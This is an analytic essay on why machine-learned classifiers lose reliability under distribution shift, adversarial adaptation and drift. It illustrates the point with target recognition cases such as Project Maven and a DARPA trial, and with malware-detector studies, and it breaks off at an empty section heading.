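# Machine learning against adapting opponents and in changing conditions, and the reliability of autonomous weapons

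## What a learned model assumes about the world

Machine learning is a way of making programs from examples instead of written rules. To make software that recognises trucks, a programmer collects pictures of trucks, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose formula until its answers fit the pictures. The resulting program is called a learned model. It is dependable to the extent that the cases it meets resemble the cases it learned from. That resemblance is unusually hard to maintain in war, because terrain, weather and equipment vary and the enemy has reasons to make things look different on purpose.

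### A classifier for trucks

An imaginary model receives an aerial image of a truck and answers "military" or "civilian". Its makers gather 60,000 images, and analysts attach the correct answer, called the label, to each. The makers set aside 10,000 images and train the model on the other 50,000. The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the pixels of an image into a probability for each label. A second formula, the loss, gives a penalty that is larger when the model assigns the correct label a lower probability. Training starts from random parameters. At each of many thousands of steps, the algorithm averages the loss over a batch of images, calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce that average, and changes each one slightly. The makers care more about the error rate, the share of images that the model labels wrongly, than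 about the loss.

The 10,000 images put aside form the test set. A low error rate on the training images is little evidence that a model works, because a large model can memorise those images. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes a 2017 demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, who gave every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a random label. The network still reached zero error on those pictures, but it did no better than chance on new ones because the random labels gave it nothing to learn. Testing on unseen cases exposes this kind of failure. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, traces what may be the first use of such a test to Woody Bledsoe, who worked with handwritten characters that Bell Labs researchers had scanned around 1959. Bledsoe trained on 40 writers, tested on 10 others, and got about 60% of the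 test characters wrong. Because he divided the data by writer, his test measured how well the method coped with unfamiliar handwriting. The makers of a truck classifier face the same choice when they decide whether images from one flight may appear in both the training and test sets.

### Induction and the no-free-lunch theorem

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as from trucks already seen to trucks not yet seen. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume asked what reasoning supports it. He asked, for example, why we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, a premise that Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Logic alone cannot establish this premise, because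 we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, since arguing that the resemblance will continue because it has held so far assumes the principle. Hume attributed such inferences to custom and did not advise anyone to stop making them. Philosophers still dispute whether his argument shows that they are unjustified.

A related problem in machine learning can be stated mathematically. Suppose each truck image is described by three yes-or-no features: whether the truck has a canvas cover, whether it travels in a column, and whether the road is paved. There are then eight possible kinds of image. If the training set covers six, the two unseen kinds have four possible combinations of correct labels. Whatever the classifier answers for those two kinds, it gets both right in one of the four cases, exactly one right in two cases, and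 neither right in the remaining case, so its average error across the four cases is one half. This is true whether the algorithm extends the pattern in the training data, reverses it, or ignores the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through this case with bowls of oatmeal, tasty or not, instead of trucks.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the general result. For any two learning algorithms, there are, in a loose sense, "as many" possible worlds in which the first has the lower expected error on unseen cases as worlds in which the second does. This holds even when one is cross-validation, which chooses among candidate algorithms by picking the one that did best on held-out data, and the other is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that did worst.

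The no-free-lunch theorem depends on averaging over every possible way of labelling the unseen cases, with equal weight given to each. Under that weighting, the training data carry no information about the unseen cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example that after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Critics have therefore taken the theorem to mean that all algorithms do equally badly in a universe where nobody can learn anything. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning can succeed only if such artificial cases are excluded.

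Wolpert expressly denied in his 1996 paper that algorithms perform equally well in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that the theorems do not recommend equal weighting as a description of the world. He argues that anyone who prefers one algorithm must justify the choice with an assumption about the problems it will face. Remarking that the real world is not uniformly random is not enough, since that leaves open which algorithm suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of justification falls on Wolpert, because he gives no good reason to weight the possibilities equally, or to assign them probabilities at all. Their reply seems right, but a weaker result still holds. Any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Every such procedure therefore has an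 inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others.

For the trucks, the bias might be a tendency to give similar-looking images the same label, which may work very well. The theorem does not show that the classifier is likely to fail in the field, let alone that it will. It also does not address the separate claim that war requires more than induction.

### What a test score guarantees

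The makers can check whether the bias suits the trucks by measuring the classifier's errors on test images. If the labels were random, it would get about half the images wrong. But this check also depends on an assumption.

Here, a distribution is the set of probabilities with which different cases and their correct answers occur in a given setting. For aerial images of trucks, it includes how often trucks appear in shade, how many are military, and what the military ones look like from above. The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that training cases and later cases come independently from one unchanging distribution. If it holds, the classifier has a true error, which is the probability that it mislabels a new image from that distribution. The test error is an estimate of this probability.

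Hoeffding's inequality, from a 1963 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, limits how far off the estimate can be. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of any bounded independent quantities. Score each test image 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and for n images the inequality becomes:

P( |test error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and n to 10,000 gives a margin of ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. If the truck classifier mislabels 300 of its 10,000 test images, a test error of 3%, its makers can be 95% confident that the true error lies between roughly 1.6% and 4.4%.

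This guarantee is strong and takes little work to get. It holds for a model of any size, and it doesn't require knowing how the model reaches its answers or what the distribution looks like. A rough estimate needs few test cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates that 185 suffice for a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence, while a margin of one point at 99% takes 26,492. The bound is cautious for good classifiers, because it is very loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes. At an error near 3%, the usual normal approximation puts the margin at about a third of a point.

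The independence assumption is easily broken, though. Ten thousand frames from twenty flights are far from ten thousand independent images, because frames from one flight share the light, the road and often the trucks. If the makers adjust a model based on its test score and test it again on the same images, the new version is also no longer independent of those images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows that for k successive versions adjusted this way, the worst-case gap between test error and true error grows like √(k/n), where n is the number of test images, compared with √(log k / n) for k versions chosen in advance. Studies of popular benchmarks have found much less overfitting to the test set than this worst case allows.

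### The step that fails

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* sets out the proof behind the guarantee. The trained model is held fixed, and each test image scores 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The expected value of this score is the model's error on P, the distribution that produced the images. If the images are independent, the average score over many of them is likely to be close to the expected value, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds how close. The weak point is the next step, where the makers assume the model will have the same error in use.

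That last step is correct if the images in use also come from P. If they come from another distribution, Q, the test average still settles close to the error under P and the inequality remains true, but it has no term for Q and so doesn't bound the error under Q. Collecting more test images from P makes the estimate of the error under P more precise, but that error may differ from the error in use.

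Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of trucks in the open and 21% of trucks under trees. If 90% of the test images show open ground, the overall error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%, as before. If the same model is then used on a wooded front where 70% of the trucks stand under trees, its error is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 21% = 15%. The error rises because the mix of images has changed, although the model still treats any given image the same way. The error could in principle reach 100%, since Q could consist entirely of images that the model gets wrong. Any guarantee for use under Q therefore needs a further assumption about how Q relates to P. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) states that good performance under the i.i.d. assumption gives no guidance for data from outside the original distribution.

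Makers of data sets can hide the problem without meaning to. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the making of MNIST, for decades a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the original data, Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two sets and split them again. This made the i.i.d. assumption far more plausible, but the test no longer measured whether a model trained on the employees' digits could read the students'. An army that pools the images from all its exercises and splits them at random does the same thing, and gets a sound estimate of performance on further exercises of the same kind.

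A model may lose accuracy even when new data closely imitate the original conditions. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, by the same procedures as the old ones. Every model they tried lost a significant amount of accuracy, though the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that in image classification generally, rankings carry over between data sets but accuracy figures do not. This gives a buyer some reason to trust test results when choosing between two truck classifiers, but a commander can't rely on those results to know how often the better one will be wrong.

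### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right on a given distribution. It was 97% for the trucks in the original test. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between two mistakes with very different consequences: calling a civilian truck military and calling a military truck civilian.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when the inputs or conditions change. Ben Braiek and Khomh insist that the term means little without specifying which changes and how much loss is tolerable. One measure they describe divides accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones. For the move to the wooded front, this ratio is 85/97, or about 0.88. A robust model can still perform poorly, for example if it is right 70% of the time in all conditions.

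Reliability is the probability that a system performs as intended for a stated time under stated conditions. It is a property of the whole system, including the camera, the battery and the radio link, and it depends on the task. If a mission requires fifty independent classifications to all be correct, a model with 97% accuracy completes it about 22% of the time (0.97 to the fiftieth power), even if all the hardware works. Designers can raise this figure, for instance by requiring the system to take a second look from another angle before it acts.

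The harm a classifier's mistake can do depends on the classifier's role. A 2012 US Defense Department directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." If the truck classifier selects the targets, a wrong label can lead directly to a strike on a civilian. Terminal guidance is a narrower function, in which a person picks out a particular truck and onboard software steers the weapon to it through the last part of its flight. An error there may send the weapon to the wrong object, but a person still chose the intended target. Automatic target recognition software finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data, and it may only mark candidates on a screen for a person to accept or reject. An error then does harm only if that person accepts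 it, which a hurried operator may well do. The same trained model could serve in all three roles, but evidence that it works in one does not necessarily apply to another.

In any of these roles, the 3% measured in the test can stop holding. Conditions in use may differ from those in the training images, as when a model trained on summer photographs is used in snow. The environment may keep changing, so that a model fitted to this spring's vehicles is out of date by autumn. An opponent may work out what the model responds to and disguise military trucks as civilian ones. Rare events may cause most of the harm, and 10,000 ordinary images may not include a single aid convoy under army escort. Small differences may also grow. The model's output may also change its later inputs, as when strikes on one road push all the traffic, including civilian trucks, onto another.

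## When conditions of use differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. Moving the truck classifier from open country to a wooded front was a distribution shift, and so is taking it from summer into winter. The makers' options for dealing with a shift depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

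### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label. The distribution gives each pairing a probability, P(x, y), which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the probability of encountering image x, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label for it. In the other factoring, P(y) is the share of trucks in class y, and P(x | y) is the probability that a truck of that class produces image x.

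Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). When snow falls, for example, white roofs and fields replace brown ones, and images that were rare become common, but the correct label for any particular image does not change.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the army moves the classifier from the front, where half of all trucks are military, to a rear province, where one in twenty is. Each kind of truck looks as it did before, but the best label for an ambiguous image may change. If military trucks produce a certain blurred outline four times as often as civilian trucks do, a truck with that outline has an 80% chance of being military at the front and about a 17% chance in the province.

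Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) that a new mix of classes does not explain. The same image now has a different correct label. If the army starts carrying shells in requisitioned grain lorries, a picture of a grain lorry that was correctly labelled "civilian" in May may need a different label in July.

Label shift is often the easiest to repair. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed how to estimate the new mix of classes from unlabelled cases. If the classifier labels 90% of military trucks and 10% of civilian trucks as military, and it labels 14% of all trucks in the province as military, then the true military share s satisfies 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.14. So s is 5%, and the makers can adjust the model's probabilities to match. For covariate shift, they can retrain with extra weight on images that resemble the new setting,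 but weighting can't prepare the model for snow if no training image contains any. Pure concept shift doesn't change the images, so only new labels can reveal it. A change of season or theatre tends to mix all three kinds of shift, and the estimate for the province would be wrong if military trucks there also looked different from those in the training data.

### One model in summer and in snow

The calculation for the wooded front also applies to a change of season. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 98% of trucks in summer images and 60% of trucks in snow. On a test set with 95% summer images and 5% snow images, its accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. In a winter when 80% of the images show snow, its accuracy falls to 0.20 × 98% + 0.80 × 60% = 67.6%. Each percentage point increase in the share of snow images lowers accuracy by 0.38 points.

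The makers could have foreseen this by reporting accuracy for each kind of weather instead of one average. If their test set has 10,000 images, 500 of them show snow. Provided those images are independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy in snow within about six percentage points of the measured 60%, at 95% confidence. Reporting the scores separately takes little extra work, but it covers only conditions in the test set, so if no test image shows fog, the accuracy in fog remains unknown.

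### A bound on the error in a new setting

Hoeffding's inequality has no term for Q, the distribution in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that has one. It applies to every model h in a chosen class H, such as all the possible parameter settings of one network. Leaving out the allowance for finite samples, it is:

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

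The left-hand side is the model's error in the new setting. The term error_P(h) is its error in the original setting, which the makers can estimate from their test set.

The middle term measures how much the two settings differ, based on how often models in H disagree with each other. Any two of these models have one rate of disagreement on images from P and another on images from Q. The term is the largest gap between the two rates for any pair of models. Calculating it requires images but no labels, so an army could in principle estimate it by flying a drone over the new front.

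The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors under P and Q that any single model in H achieves. It is small if one model could do well in both settings.

The bound can be very loose. On the wooded front, the share of trucks under trees rose from 10% to 70%. If H is flexible enough to contain two models that disagree about every truck under trees but agree about every truck in the open, the middle term is 60 percentage points. With a test error of 3%, the bound is then 63% plus λ, while the actual error was 15%.

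λ is harder to estimate because it includes an error rate under Q, which nobody can measure without the correct labels there. The images alone can't replace those labels. If the army and the civilian hauliers swapped their entire fleets, the images would be exactly as before, so d(P, Q) would be zero. But a model that was right about an image under P would be wrong about it under Q, and vice versa, so the two error rates of any model would add up to 100% and λ would equal 1. A classifier with an error of 3% would now have an error of 97%, and nobody could have detected the change by studying the new images.

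People who use the bound usually assume that λ is small because a competent person could label both sets of images. That seems reasonable if the new images show snow, but not if they show requisitioned lorries. Anyone who has labels from the new setting can measure the error directly instead of using the bound, and 185 independent cases are again enough for a margin of ten points. But an army can't draw those cases from a war that hasn't begun.

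### Shortcuts and the story of the tank detector

Some models pass their tests by using patterns that don't hold in other settings. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, use "shortcut" for a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Training favours any pattern that lowers the loss. If most of the military trucks in the training images stand on dirt tracks and most of the civilian ones on asphalt, a model can score well by relying on the road surface and making little use of the trucks. Held-out images from the same flights show the same roads, so testing on them doesn't reveal this reliance.

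The usual illustration is a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it did very well on photographs they had kept out of the training data. The Army then tried it and found it useless. Somebody eventually noticed that the photographs with tanks were from cloudy days and those without were from sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

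The tank story probably never happened. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of it going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s. He found that their details contradict one another, and he found no study behind them. He thinks the story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about whether some early research might have had such a flaw. The story is therefore not evidence about tank detectors, although the mechanism it describes is real.

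In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. This difference made the source of an X-ray a strong clue to the diagnosis, and networks could identify the source from the image more than 99.9% of the time. A network trained on both sources had a 0.931 probability of scoring a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it when the images were new ones from those sources, but 0.815 when they came from a third hospital system. An army creates the same kind of clue if it trains a network on photographs of its own vehicles taken on its own ranges and satellite pictures of enemy vehicles.

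### Controlled tests

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets in which the training and test cases differ in ways that occur in real use. One task is to spot tumours in images of tissue. Networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% on images from another hospital. In a task closer to military work, models had to identify the use of a building or plot of land from a satellite image. After training on images from before 2013, they correctly classified 53% of images taken from 2016 onwards, and 32% of those from Africa. The researchers also tested existing training methods designed to resist such shifts, but these rarely beat ordinary training.

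A model's score in its original setting is still informative about how it will do in a new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the accuracy of many models before a shift against their accuracy after it. For most of the shifts studied, including the satellite images and wildlife photographs from new cameras, the points lay close to a straight line on rescaled axes. Models that did better before the shift did better after it, by a fairly predictable amount. The pattern did not hold for the tumour images or for some artificial corruptions of photographs. Finding the line for a new setting also requires labelled cases from that setting.

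The line can be misleading even where it appears. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of cases that behave differently from the whole. They found coherent groups, sometimes making up more than half of a test set, on which models that were more accurate on the original data did worse. A buyer who picks the classifier with the best overall score may therefore get the one that relies most on a shortcut, and discover this only in conditions where the shortcut fails.

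Large pretrained models, which learn from huge collections of web data before anyone adapts them to a task, have changed these results a good deal. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the older network's score fell to 25.2% and CLIP's to 60.2%.

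Models trained on web images handle sketches well partly because the web contains plenty of sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on a web collection filtered to contain only natural photographs. These models did much worse on drawings and other renditions than models whose training data included such images. The researchers concluded that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalising to new conditions. "Illusion" may be too harsh from a user's point of view, since a model trained on more conditions will encounter fewer new ones in use. But this advantage depends on what the training data contains, and the public web presumably contains few infrared images of camouflaged launchers.

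### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Shift would do less damage if models gave low confidence whenever they were likely to be wrong, because a person could then take over those cases. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the day were overconfident. For one network, which sorted small photographs into a hundred classes, confidence and accuracy differed by about 16.5 percentage points on average. They reduced this gap to just over one point with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. They chose that number using held-out images. The method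 changes the network's confidence but not the labels it picks.

That number suits the conditions in the held-out images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) corrupted test images by blurring them and in other ways, to increasing degrees. As the corruption grew, accuracy fell and calibration worsened. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but gave much less protection on badly corrupted ones. Averaging several separately trained networks gave the best results, though these also got worse. Calibration also depends on architecture. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that some newer types of image model were among the best calibrated, in both the original and changed conditions.

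Another safeguard is a detector that flags images unlike the training data, whatever label the classifier gives them. The simplest version flags every image on which the classifier's confidence is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this baseline and many later methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the baseline picked out the unfamiliar one about 85% of the time when it was very different from the training data, and about 76% of the time when it was similar. No method was best in every test. In war, an unfamiliar object is more likely to be similar to the training data, such as a known truck with a different body.

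Modelling directly how probable each image is, and flagging the improbable ones, can fail to catch unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the kind of photograph they were trained on.

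Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier have a flaw with no simple fix. Low confidence indicates that an image lies between the classes the model knows, but an unfamiliar object is not necessarily between them. A classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the picture contains the features that separate cats from dogs.

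### The US Air Force trial

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an example of misplaced confidence from an Air Force trial, which Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described in 2021. An experimental target recognition program first worked with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then switched it to a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that with the second sensor the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

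In Simpson's account, the 90% figure was the program's own confidence, though people sometimes take it for the accuracy that the makers expected. Simpson described the program as "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. So its confidence was about 65 percentage points above its accuracy, roughly four times the gap that Guo and colleagues measured before correction.

This is an official's anecdote, with a rounded figure and no technical report behind it. Simpson did not give the number of images or the program's accuracy before the change. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show which change caused the failure. A view from overhead looks very different to an image classifier, although Defense One called the change "a subtle tweak". The article also quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who attributes such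 brittleness to training data with too many images from one vantage point. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get than the footage of pedestrians that a maker of driverless cars needs, and developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff choose targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise that combined automatic target recognition with a human decision. The software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it before a message went to a rocket launcher.

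Much of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the project in 2026. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections in that period were wrong. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses. It also describes a test in which Maven took less than a second to find a shepherd walking towards the site of a planned strike, using footage in which an analyst had needed 40 seconds to notice him.

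The most quoted figures on Maven's accuracy appeared in Bloomberg in 2024. According to *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), which cites them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes the figures to Pentagon data and puts Maven's rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility generally.

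These figures come from measurements rather than an official's recollection, but people often draw more from them than they support. Neither article reports how many images the testers used, or how often Maven marked a tank where there was none. Neither reports how well people did on images with snow, so Maven's 30% should not be compared with the soldiers' 84%. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% is therefore probably best read as the score of one group of analysts on one set of images.

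Manson's later reporting closely fits covariate shift. Algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. *Point, click, destroy* gives the earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70%. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, to tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, or to pick out objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

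The Americans then collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the algorithms. The suppliers sometimes did this overnight, according to Bateman and Manson (2026) in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. Scores began to recover, though Manson doesn't say how far. The recovery suggests that unfamiliar conditions caused much of the collapse, since the same suppliers did better with the right pictures. But the recovery took time, and it depended on American satellites being able to photograph the Russian column.

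Maven was useful in Ukraine well before it was accurate. Kraus reports that by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it sent 267 with Maven's help. People reviewed the detections and had many false ones to discard. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after its introduction there. How serious that is depends on how many real targets a square kilometre contains (the base rate).

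The record at sea is also mixed. From 2023 the Americans gathered a lot of imagery of Chinese ships, and they have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the algorithms rely on a vessel's only camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. In the interview with Bateman, Manson said that automatic target recognition aboard the drones intended for a fight against such ships had not been successful.

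Officials have since spoken mainly about speed and scale. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a claim by the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, that one targeting cell had cut its time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000, twice the figure for January. The NGA has also created formal criteria for the accuracy and reliability of models, and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that it has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Accreditation is a sensible step, but without published error rates outsiders can learn little from it about how well the models work. The percentages from 2024 and earlier describe old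 software in particular places, so they can't be used to estimate how Maven's current models perform.

Even a perfect detection score would not measure mistakes about what a detected object means. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a vehicle that Maven detected, and that human observers had missed, near the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. The dispute is about who was in the vehicle, which Maven had detected correctly.

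Outdated information can have the same effect as concept shift, even when recognition works correctly. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once stood inside a naval compound, but the correct label for the site had changed years earlier. Livingstone reports that sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN the military had drawn up the coordinates from intelligence that did not reflect the school's presence.

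### The Marines and the cardboard box

The Squad X program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, developed a system to detect people approaching a squad. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described a trial of it to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who recounts it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach and touch the robot that carried it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled, and one walked up behind a fir tree that he had stripped.

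The correct answer for a somersaulting Marine was still "person", but the Marines looked different from the people in the training data, who were walking. The Marines moved this way deliberately, so the trial is also an example of adversarial adaptation.

Like Simpson's account, this is an official's anecdote about an early system, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not indicate what AI could do even in 2023. The sample is also small. If the eight attempts had been independent, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, a detection rate above about 31% against tricks of this kind, but at least four of the Marines worked in pairs, so the evidence is weaker. The account also omits how often the system detected Marines who walked up to it without tricks that day, so it is unclear how much the tricks contributed.

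## When the environment keeps changing

Ben-David and colleagues' bound compares two fixed distributions, P for training and Q for use. In a long war, Q keeps changing because the trucks, roads and weather at the front are different in June, October and December. An environment is non-stationary if its distribution changes over time, and P_t is the distribution at time t. Drift is continuing distribution shift.

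Drift is sudden when P_t jumps, for example if an army repaints all its vehicles in one night. It is gradual when P_t moves in small steps, as when losses and deliveries replace one type of truck with another over a year. It is recurring when an earlier distribution comes back, as when snow returns every winter. The type of drift affects which old images are worth keeping. After a sudden change, last month's images may be useless, while under recurring drift, images from last January may be a better guide to this January than images from December.

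Security researchers usually call any of these changes "concept drift", whether or not the correct labels change. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that covariate, label and concept shift are hard to separate in a finite sample.

### Learning from the future

Suppose the makers of the truck classifier collect images for two years, and a new type of truck enters service in month 18. They shuffle all the images and set aside a fifth for testing. About four-fifths of the images of the new truck end up in the training set, so the model learns to recognise it and does well on those in the test set. But a model deployed in month 12 would have been trained on no images of the new truck. Shuffling makes the i.i.d. assumption hold in the test, much as mixing the writers did for MNIST, but the assumption still fails once the model is deployed.

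In a time-ordered test, researchers train the model on earlier cases and test it on later ones. This requires dated cases from a long period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however researchers split it. Armies publish few dated image collections, so the best evidence comes from malware (malicious software) detection, where researchers have large public archives of dated programs.

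### TESSERACT

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, gathered 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malware, close to estimates of the share in circulation. They tested two well-known detectors: Drebin, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that the detector catches):

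F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With randomly mixed data, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32. Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised 965 false alarms. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split tends to put at least one member of every family into the training set, but in real use new families keep appearing.

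Besides putting the dates in order, a test must use malware and harmless apps from the same period. If the malware is older, a model can separate the two by age, for example by which Android functions existed at the time. The share of malware must also be realistic. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised it to 90% in both training and testing, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96, and the decline almost disappeared. Those scores mean very little, since a program that flagged every app in such a test would get 0.95.

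Rankings of image classifiers often survive a change of data set, but the rankings of these Android malware detectors did not. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the detectors studied but declined the most over time, while a neural network using Drebin's features declined the least. That order changed in an extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which used 259,230 apps and tested on four years instead of two. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and the neural network's fell further, from 0.84 to 0.36. The researchers also found weaker drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the size of these falls is specific to Android.

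### How common the mistake is

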